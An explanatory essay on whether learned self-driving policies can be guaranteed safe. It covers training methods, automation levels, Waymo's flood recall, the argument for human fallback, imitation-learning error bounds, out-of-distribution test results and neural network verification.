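# Whether learned self-driving systems can be guaranteed safe, and why people still stand behind them

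## How a car learns to drive, and who takes over when it fails

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a trip. The computer receives data from cameras and, in many designs, from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Early systems relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. The core of a modern system is a learned driving policy. This is software, usually a neural network, that engineers train on data to map what the car senses to how it moves.

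Two American companies use such policies in different ways. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in ten major cities and provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Tesla mostly sells cars whose owners may let the software drive while they watch it. It also runs a taxi service, which had covered nearly 2 million miles without a supervising driver by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

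Nobody wrote down the rules that a learned policy follows, so nobody can read and check them. People have therefore long disputed whether anyone can guarantee that such a car is safe, and what humans should still do in it or for it.

### The training loop

Training usually starts with imitation. Engineers record human drivers and store the recordings as pairs, each made of a situation *s* (the road and everyone on it) and the action *a* that the driver took. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, a study of automated city buses, give the usual objective. The computer adjusts the network until the average of

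‖π(s) − a‖²

over all the recordings is as small as possible. Here π(s) is the action the policy would take in situation *s*, so the formula penalises the squared gap between the machine's choice and the human's.

The weakness is that this average covers only the recorded situations. If no recorded driver met a flooded underpass, such a scene adds nothing to the average, and the policy's behaviour there results only from its fit to other scenes. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it later meets.

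Reinforcement learning narrows the gap by having the policy drive in a simulator, where it collects rewards and penalties and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a second model, the Critic, that grades the driving. The simulated traffic has to react when the car brakes or swerves, which a replay of recorded traffic can't do. The simulator that Waymo (2026) calls its World Model also generates artificial camera and lidar images. One published clip starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with synthetic images. Simulation lets the policy practise in a much wider range of situations, but someone or something has to generate each situation first, such as a flood.

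New failures appear after release. When a safety driver is on board, these failures are flagged by disengagements, in which the system or the person supervising it ends automated driving during a trip. Yang and colleagues count only lasting switches from stable automated driving to manual control. For each one, they extract a slice of the log, taking care to include the moments before the takeover, because the policy's mistake tends to come first and emergency manoeuvres may contaminate what follows. From that slice they generate safe variants, with small shifts of position or speed from which the bus can recover, and unsafe ones, for instance by inserting a slow vehicle ahead.

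Retraining then teaches the network to copy the human's correction, separate safe variants from unsafe ones, and stay close to the old policy, all at once. Staying close to the old policy matters because a network tuned on a handful of failures easily overfits to them. The buses receive the new version only if it passes tests on both ordinary scenes and disengagement scenes. Yang and colleagues report planning performance 48.6% better than with plain retraining, but this figure compares two training methods and doesn't measure how safe the bus is. They also describe the updates as running without human supervision, although the training data comes from people taking the wheel.

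Waymo's taxis have no such person, so the Critic searches the driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the policy on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version once its safety framework, in Waymo's words, "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". The company says its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than it has recorded from human drivers, so the policy increasingly learns from its own driving.

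Each release therefore puts a somewhat different driving policy on the road, and some faults come to light only afterward. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because its cars had driven past stopped school buses (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). It recalled thousands again after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

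### One network or several parts

A modular system splits driving into separate programs. One finds pedestrians, another tracks cars, another reads traffic lights, and a planner combines their outputs. Engineers can test each program alone and, after a mistake, look for the one that caused it. But the programs are joined by a complicated set of hand-built connections, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls unmaintainable at scale.

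An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that such a system can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. But a purely end-to-end system doesn't have to produce any intermediate output, such as "deep water, forty metres ahead", that an engineer or a second program could check.

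Tesla uses an end-to-end network. Version 15 began to reach early-access customers in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Waymo uses a few large networks, trained jointly, that also output explicit objects and road layout. A separate safety layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He was talking about competitors, and he has a product to defend. Waymo describes its own safety layer as AI-based too, so Waymo and its competitors all drive with learned software but differ in how they structure and check it.

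### Who drives, who watches, who is the fallback

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels. *J3016* (2021), the current version of its standard, ranks the levels by how the person and the machine divide the work, and does not measure how well either does it.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
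| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | Person, with the system doing one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2: partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, on request |
| 4: high automation | System, within set limits | System | System |
| 5: full automation | System, wherever a human driver could manage | System | System |

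In the standard, an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 is the easiest to misunderstand, because the car appears to do everything. SAE's chart for the public, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), states that the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals. The level also describes a person's role, regardless of how they behave. According to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the international counterpart of J3016, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running is still the driver.

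The "set limits" in the table are the operational design domain, or ODD, meaning the places, roads, weather, speeds and hours engineers design the system for. An ODD can be very narrow. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is what happens when the system fails or leaves its design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk can remain, because the definition covers a car that stops in its lane as well as one that pulls on to the shoulder.

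### One flooded road at three levels

Suppose a car is doing 40 miles an hour and water covers the lane ahead.

At Level 2, the driver must catch the system's mistakes. Tesla's notes for version 15, which Teslarati reprints, list improved "avoidance of deep standing water", but the product's name still includes "Supervised". If the network misjudges the water, the car may give no warning, so the driver has to see the water, notice that the car isn't slowing enough, and brake.

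At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over. The system must detect that it cannot go on, send a request to intervene, and keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes control. At 40 miles an hour a car covers about 18 metres every second, so to give even three seconds' notice the system must recognise a flooded road from more than 50 metres away, unless the car slows in the meantime. If the system misses the water, it sends no request. Some Level 3 systems can pull over where the shoulder is clear, but ISO and SAE International note that a system at this level "cannot guarantee" a minimal risk condition in every case. If nobody responds to a request, a separate vehicle function may brake the car to a halt in its path.

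On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi, a Level 4 car, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road in San Antonio, Texas, with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down, and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Ten days later Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the recall documents, which describe a car that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a lane that might be impassable. The software could therefore detect a possible danger and carry on, and there was no driver to overrule it.

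Waymo first shrank the design domain. The Next Web reports that it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, which was still unfinished in May. SFist reports that earlier Waymo cars had stopped in traffic over small puddles, and guesses that the later behaviour was an over-correction. Whether or not that is right, a policy that stops more readily for water will also stop for more puddles.

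In November 2026, several Waymo taxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and held up traffic, and the company paused its service there, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays an account that the water was up to three feet deep in places. Driving on would have been worse, but stopping in the road shifted part of the problem to everyone behind the taxis.

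### Four jobs for a person

People say that a human "stays in the loop" of a self-driving car, and the phrase covers four jobs that have little in common.

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises the system by watching continuously, noticing errors and stepping in without being asked. At Level 3, the person must instead be receptive to a takeover request. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can react to without having watched it. The person at Level 3 must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre.

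In remote assistance, a person advises the car from a distance. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, a person can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. The automated driving system (ADS) controls steering and braking throughout. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, likewise describes guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". In remote driving, a person at a distance directly controls the car's movement, and SAE does not count this as automation.

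Countries differ on which remote work counts as driving. BSI (2023), a British glossary, counts a person as driving remotely even if they only monitor the surroundings, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. European Union rules, which the French transport directorate summarises in DGITM (2024), provide for a "remote intervention operator" who may perform some tasks of an on-board attendant but may not drive.

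For safety, the human's distance from the car matters less than who has to notice the trouble first. A supervisor has to notice it, while a remote assistant normally waits for the car to call. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls are a cost problem, whereas the dangerous car is the one that should call and does not. Too many calls at once can still strand a fleet, as they did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. An assistant could have told the taxi in San Antonio to stay out of the water, provided the car asked in time.

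### Four meanings of "guaranteed safe"

The word "guarantee" is just as elastic, and much of the quarrel over learned driving comes from people using it in different senses.

The strongest sense of "guaranteed safe" is **proof in all conditions**, which means showing that the car will cause no avoidable harm in any situation that could arise on any road. A single counterexample would disprove this, and what happened in San Antonio would have been enough. Proving it would also require a mathematical description of everything that could happen on a road, which nobody has.

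**Proof under stated assumptions** is more modest. Take a car at speed *v* that needs a time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b*. It stops within

v·t + v²/(2b).

At 40 miles an hour, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 36 metres to stop. If the system always recognises water from farther away than that, it can always stop in time, and this is a real proof. But if a wet road halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to about 62 metres, and the car could end up in the water even though the algebra is correct. The proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if its premises are true, including the premise that the system recognises water and then stops.

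A **statistical bound** puts an upper limit on how often harm happens, without claiming that it cannot happen. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, and such crashes occur independently at a constant rate, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Showing that a crash happens less than once in 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without one. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* also argues statistically, using the average time between failures. Mobileye, which competes with Tesla, contends that each tenfold improvement is harder than the last and that end-to-end systems will stop improving far short of what driverless use requires. A single flood hardly changes a bound based on a hundred million miles. Retraining is a bigger problem, because earlier versions of the policy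 drove those miles.

Last, there is a **judgement of acceptable risk**, in which somebody weighs the evidence, which may include proofs and bounds, and decides that society can tolerate the remaining risk. The usual legal and engineering test is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo applies before each release. The document arguing that a car meets this test is called a safety case. A car that passes the test can still crash. The Next Web observes that the flood recall does not contradict Waymo's claim to be safer per mile than human drivers. Waymo recalled the cars anyway, since a good average does not make a fault acceptable once its maker has found it and can repair it.

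## The view that no learned driver can be guaranteed safe

Several safety engineers hold that nobody can prove a learned driving policy safe in all conditions, and some conclude that a person must remain available as a backup. Koopman gives the fullest version of this argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Missy Cummings, a specialist in human-machine systems and former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, makes much the same case in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum. In Europe, Burton and McDermid (2023) support the view in *Closing the gaps*, a University of York report, as does Andreas Amoroso of the car-parts maker Continental in *On the Safety of A* (2023), written for the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

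Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can specify in advance everything that a car will meet on the road.
2. A learned policy has no complete written specification, so engineers cannot verify it against one.
3. The policy makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training data.
4. Retraining mends some of these mistakes, fails to mend others, and may cause new ones.
5. So nobody can certify any release of the policy as safe in all conditions.
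6. So a person must stay in reserve, to take over or to advise.

Burton and McDermid accept that some uncertainty will remain and ask how to keep the resulting risk tolerable. Amoroso concludes that engineers must estimate safety statistically over the whole life of the product. Cummings wants stricter government oversight but expressly opposes a ban. Of these engineers, only Koopman insists on human involvement. He considers robotaxis unviable for general use without remote assistants, except within tightly constrained operating limits.

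### The open road

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, uses the term "open world" for a setting where any system will encounter new things. A system will encounter them even inside its operational design domain. If a company restricts its taxis to one city in dry weather, someone there will still cross the road in a costume that the fleet's cameras have never recorded.

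Koopman argues that there are many kinds of rare event, and he compares training data to a million lottery tickets. Those tickets probably include no grand prize, so anyone who studied only them would miss the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile.

Collecting more data helps slowly, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. The car then meets some odd situation about every 1,000 miles. A company with 200 million recorded miles will have recorded only about 18% of the kinds, so its cars will still meet an unrecorded kind about every 1,200 miles. With a billion recorded miles, that will happen about every 2,700 miles. Most of these encounters would be harmless, and enough recording would eventually cover all million kinds. But Koopman claims that the real list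 is endless for practical purposes, because the world keeps changing and ordinary things combine in new ways.

In his example of such a combination, a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data surely includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the bottom of the pole is attached to the road.

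Safety standards already allow for the possibility of undiscovered hazards. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Developers following it search for the conditions that trigger such hazards and argue that any undiscovered triggers are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how unlikely is sufficient, and they expect unknown triggers to "inevitably remain" in systems this complex.

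It helps to narrow the design domain until engineers understand everything in it, but the car must then recognise when it has left that domain, for example because fog has come down. The National Academies note that a fog detector built on machine learning will make mistakes too.

### A driver with no written specification

In conventional safety engineering, one person writes down what the software must do and another checks the software against that document. For a learned component, the National Academies report observes, the training data takes the place of the document. The data is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible lidar reading. Engineers have to assume that when a situation falls between two recorded ones, the policy's behavior will too. In Koopman's example, a policy trained only on data from dry roads and wet roads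 may treat a road that is damp after rain as completely dry.

Verifying a driving policy against written traffic law is difficult because the law's words have to be connected to the network's input. "Yield to pedestrians" is a clear instruction for a person, but the network receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody has managed to write down which grids contain a pedestrian. If someone could, there would be little need to train a network to find pedestrians.

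Safety and machine-learning specialists considered the problem at a 2024 seminar that Koopman helped organise. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, although they knew of successful proofs about the parts of a system that make decisions and plan paths. Proofs about whole networks do exist on a small scale. Those in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) cover only steering, with a single camera, on two simulated roads.

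Even the human side of the specification is disorganized. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. Burton and McDermid call the gap between what people intend and what they have specified the "semantic gap". It tends to widen as a machine takes over decisions from a person, because the machine lacks the person's understanding of the context. Closing the gap matters because even perfect software can do something dangerous, as Koopman remarks in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*.

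Part of this problem is older than machine learning. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack an exact definition of a pedestrian, though its engineers could at least read its rules.

### How small errors grow

The effect of distribution shift on the error rate is simple arithmetic. Let ε be the policy's error rate in familiar situations, η its error rate in unfamiliar ones, and δ the share of situations that are unfamiliar. The overall error rate is

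(1 − δ)ε + δη.

Suppose the error rate in familiar situations, ε, is 0.0001, and the rate in unfamiliar ones, η, is 0.5. If one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, the overall error rate is about 0.0006, which is six times ε, and five in six errors come from the unfamiliar situations. Testing on familiar scenes measures ε but not η.

The National Academies report lists three sources of shift. The training data may cover part of the design domain poorly, a simulator may differ from the real world, or rare cases may become more common than they were in the data. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so an increase in the frequency of rare cases is enough to raise the error rate.

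A policy that only copies human drivers can also cause the shift through its own mistakes. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car half a metre from the kerb. If the policy drifts there, it has little to copy, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this as a bound. Take a run of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Write J(π\*) for the expert's expected total cost and J(π) for the policy's. If the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε *in the situations that the expert visits*, then

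J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

One factor of T appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because it may then keep making mistakes on every remaining step.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a run lasts 100 seconds if the policy makes ten decisions a second. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, the policy would average Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run. The bound for copying is T²ε = 100, a thousand times as many. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake averages 48, about half the bound, because it finishes roughly nine runs in ten without error and drives wrongly for about half of each remaining run. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, which means that for some problems the number of mistakes does grow with T². But the bound is an upper limit, and a car that drifts slightly can often drift back.

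Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a policy on the expert's driving, as usual. Then they let the policy drive and record the situations it reaches. The expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each one. The engineers add these pairs to the old data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. The policy learns how to recover from half a metre off the kerb because an earlier version went there and an expert supplied the right actions.

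After enough rounds, and with unlimited sample runs in each round, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + a constant,

where the constant does not grow with T. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. When the expert can quickly put things right, u is small. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the main term is 0.1 instead of 100.

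That improvement depends on ε and u both being small. Here ε is an error rate over the situations that the successive policies visited, which are messier than the expert's, so it may well be larger than 0.0001. And u is not always small, because no expert can rescue a taxi that a flood is already carrying into a creek. Ross and colleagues say that u is of order T in the worst case, which brings the bound back to T²ε.

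Modern training uses the same idea. The city buses and Waymo's taxis both supply data from wherever the policy itself goes, and simulator practice also exposes a policy to the consequences of its own mistakes. The T² bound describes pure copying, so it poorly predicts how a current robotaxi will perform.

Even the better bound limits only *average* cost. An average of 0.1 mistakes per run could mean one isolated slip in every tenth run, or 9,999 perfect runs followed by one in which the policy does the wrong thing at all 1,000 steps. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a passenger. The average also covers only the kinds of run that training included.

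### What happens in unfamiliar scenes

The theory does not give a value for η, so it has to be measured. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) did this by building 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Any difference in performance should come from the change. They tested seven learned driving models that had not trained on the changed scenes, and repeated each test with three random seeds.

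| Model | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
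| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Exact data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The success rate of the seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their performance on the familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it received the exact position of every object from the simulator, so better perception would not have prevented the drop.

On one set of routes, a wall blocks the road, and in most versions the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest learned models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also drove on, even though it had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided with them in 87% of cases, and its written explanations often mentioned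 a car or cyclist that wasn't there. PlanT 2.0 steered perfectly around roadworks until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning barrier in place. Its score then dropped from 100 to 0, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to the cones.

The models did much better when the correct response was to slow down for something ahead. In those scenes the four strongest lost only 7.2% of a combined score for success and driving quality, against 53.6% in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting behind a complete blockage. Most of them also handled defaced stop signs. They had learned some general lessons about braking, but in scenes they could not interpret they usually kept following the lane, whereas a cautious human would probably slow down.

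CARLA is only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to real roads. The seven models are research systems with far less training than a commercial fleet's. The rule-based driver's small loss of 1.8% does not show that rules generalise better, since the team had extended its rules to handle these very scenes. The experiment does show that a model can score highly on familiar routes without having learned that a car cannot drive through a wall. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) also holds that competence on familiar routes does not carry over to rare ones, but it relies partly on earlier work by the same researchers, so it adds little independent evidence.

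Real cars have made similar errors. In March 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings recounts Cruise's explanation that the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the rear correctly. Many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar. One crash can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that extra sensors don't protect a car if the software discards their data.

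### Why a repair can do damage elsewhere

After a failure, engineers can add the scene to the training data and train again. Koopman argues that new scenes will keep appearing and that "the training to fix an edge case might not work". For example, he cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behaviour is especially hard to remove from end-to-end networks, because it can be laborious to work out which new data would change it. He gives no figures for how often retraining fails.

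Repairing a network's response to one scene can break its response to another. The same numbers, called weights, contribute to its response in many situations, so training that adjusts them for one scene generally shifts the response in others. With hand-written rules, a programmer can often change one without affecting the rest.

A toy policy with one weight illustrates this. Suppose the car brakes whenever *w* × *r* is greater than 1, where *r* measures how much the road ahead reflects light. A puddle has *r* = 2.0 and a flood has *r* = 2.4. With *w* = 0.6, the products are 1.2 and 1.44, so the car brakes for both, and passengers complain about the braking for puddles. Engineers retrain until *w* = 0.4, which lowers the products to 0.8 and 0.96, so the car brakes for neither. After the San Antonio flood, SFist speculated that a similar over-correction had occurred.

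A real network has millions of weights or more and can learn to tell puddles from floods if the retraining data contains both. If the data contains only puddles, nothing in the training objective preserves how the network behaves around floods. Engineers call the resulting loss of old skills "catastrophic forgetting". Release tests like those for the city buses can catch damage to skills on the test list, but not to skills that nobody thought to test.

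We therefore know much less about how often retraining makes a commercial car worse at something than about whether learned policies fail in unfamiliar scenes. Retraining can cause such harm, and developers take precautions against it, but neither fact shows how often it happens. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a repair *may* do harm, which is enough to mean that developers would have to check a proof again for each new release. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, extends the worry to road experience, which every software update potentially invalidates.

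A policy can become less reliable even when engineers leave it unchanged. Cummings points out that a fleet's bus detection may get worse when the fleet moves to a city with different buses. New kinds of scooter and new road layouts have the same effect. Engineers must either keep a policy fixed while road conditions change or update it and lose some of the earlier evidence for its safety.

### Does the conclusion follow?

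The first four premises support the conclusion that nobody can certify a learned policy for all conditions. Amoroso goes further and says he will demonstrate that any car at Level 4 or above needs at least one AI component, so that its safety "cannot be guaranteed anymore" in the old sense. His article previews a conference talk and doesn't contain the demonstration, but the general conclusion hardly depends on it. The National Academies report says that verification of large networks has to rely on testing, and testing can only sample an open world. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most published systems offer better benchmark results but no formal guarantee.

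This conclusion rules out only the strongest kind of guarantee. A proof under stated assumptions, a statistical bound and a judgement that the risk is acceptable all remain possible. The conclusion is also about what people can know, and failing to prove a policy safe does not show that it is unsafe. A policy could crash a tenth as often as human drivers and still be impossible to certify for all conditions. Koopman himself writes that the question was never whether developers can catch every edge case. He asks whether they can catch enough for people to live with the rest, and he thinks that point is easily a decade away, if it can be reached.

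Human drivers cannot be guaranteed safe either. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour in ordinary traffic and then licenses that person to drive in ice, fog and floods. If driving alone required proof of safety in all conditions, nobody could do it. The argument counts against learned policies in particular only if they fail more often or more seriously than people, or in ways that are harder to manage. Their failures may be harder to manage because a fault in a fleet's software is present in thousands of cars at once, as Waymo's recalls show, while a bad human driver drives only one car at a time. But a company can also correct that fault in all of those cars, which is not possible with human drivers.

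The largest gap in the argument is in its last step, from "no certificate" to "a person in reserve". Something must deal with the situations that the policy cannot handle, but it need not be a person. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, leaves this open by asking "who/what" deals with a departure from the specified operating environment. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead might slow down by itself, as the National Academies report recommends, and approach until it can see better. It might also stop, although stopping can cause other problems. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise taxis that had lost contact with their operations centre. A company could also shrink the design domain, or decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and use no reserve.

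This supports using a person as the backup only if people do better *in the very cases where the policy fails*. Average skill doesn't settle whether they do. Someone who drives worse than the machine overall can still be a valuable backup if they can tell a photograph of a road from a real one when the machine can't. But even a better driver is little use if the same fog blinds them both, and a remote assistant looking through a muddy camera has the same obscured view that led the car to fail.

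A rough formula shows what has to hold. Let *q* be the share of situations in which the policy errs, *d* the chance that the person learns of the error in time, and *h* the chance that the person then does the right thing. Let *f* be the share of the policy's correct decisions that the person spoils by interfering. The share of errors that remains is

q(1 − dh) + (1 − q)f.

Suppose the policy errs in 10 of every 100,000 situations, and the person is alerted to half of these errors in time and handles 80% of those correctly. The person then prevents four errors, or 40% of the total. But if the person also spoils four correct decisions in every 100,000, the benefit disappears. As the policy improves, there are fewer errors to catch, so it takes fewer spoiled decisions to cancel the benefit.

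Koopman appeals to common sense to defend keeping humans in reserve. People have edge cases too, he says, but they often notice that something feels wrong, reduce their exposure to risk and find a way through. This is plausible, and the models that sped into a photograph of a road lend it some support. But he offers no measurement of how people perform in the situations a robotaxi cannot handle. He also sets conditions on the help. The car must detect when it needs help. The human assistant must understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and must have the time and the controls to resolve it. The company must also guard against the assistant's mistakes. If a car requests the colour of a traffic light and the assistant gets it wrong, the car cannot correct the answer before it enters the junction.

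The requirement that the car ask for help is a problem for the argument. A learned policy errs in unfamiliar situations, often because it takes them for familiar ones. The National Academies report explains that a network learns only the features its training task requires, so a new object that differs in some other feature can look like an old one. When that happens, nothing prompts the car to ask for help. Koopman concedes that machine learning tends towards overconfidence in edge cases and that the problem is far from solved. A remote assistant can therefore help when the car detects that it is uncertain, but a case like the printed wall requires somebody who is already watching the road.

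## The view that fixed safety rules can supply the guarantee

The watcher could also be a program. Some engineers would let the learned policy propose each manoeuvre and have simpler software reject the dangerous ones, using rules that people wrote and can read. They offer a proof of safety that holds under stated assumptions, not in all conditions, and argue that it is strong enough to base a system on.

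Fixed rules are attractive for software that changes with every release, because a proof about the rules stays valid when engineers retrain the policy they constrain, while a proof about the policy itself would no longer apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye make this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They reject testing by mileage partly because any change to the planning software would restart the count.

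Engineers can try to prove that the car is safe by verifying the network itself, checking each plan, or guaranteeing that the car can always stop safely.

### Proofs about the network itself

A verification tool takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It then proves that every input in the range gives an output with that property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

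Suppose a car brakes whenever a network with a single neuron, which computes max(0, 2x − y), outputs more than 1. If x is between 1 and 1.2 and y is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output is at least 2 × 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the car brakes for every input in that range. No amount of testing could establish this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

In a larger network, the tool passes such ranges from layer to layer, and they tend to become wider than the true ranges. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 1 and 1.2, their difference is always zero, but subtracting the range from itself gives −0.2 to 0.2. Tools reduce this error by tracking how the neurons depend on each other and cutting the input range into smaller pieces. Each piece gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

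Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks on which seven such tools competed. They ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 138 million. These were some of the tasks:

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | Its turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
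| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its full range |
| Traffic-sign recogniser | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same under limited changes to the pixels |
| Indoor object recogniser | 0.5–7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

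The organisers set these tasks, but the tools did not necessarily solve them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That part excluded the transformers, the traffic signs and VGG-16. Many of today's large AI models are transformers, but the competition's versions had only two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. These small versions classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

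The tools can also be wrong. Under the strictest scoring, the organisers counted 62 answers from three tools as incorrect or unsupported, though 55 of these came from one tool whose "proofs" are acknowledged to be only high-confidence estimates. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. A developer would therefore have to verify the network as it runs on the car's own chip.

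The competition continued with *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods that developers use to train large models across many processors. More computing power may therefore raise the limit on the size of networks that can be verified.

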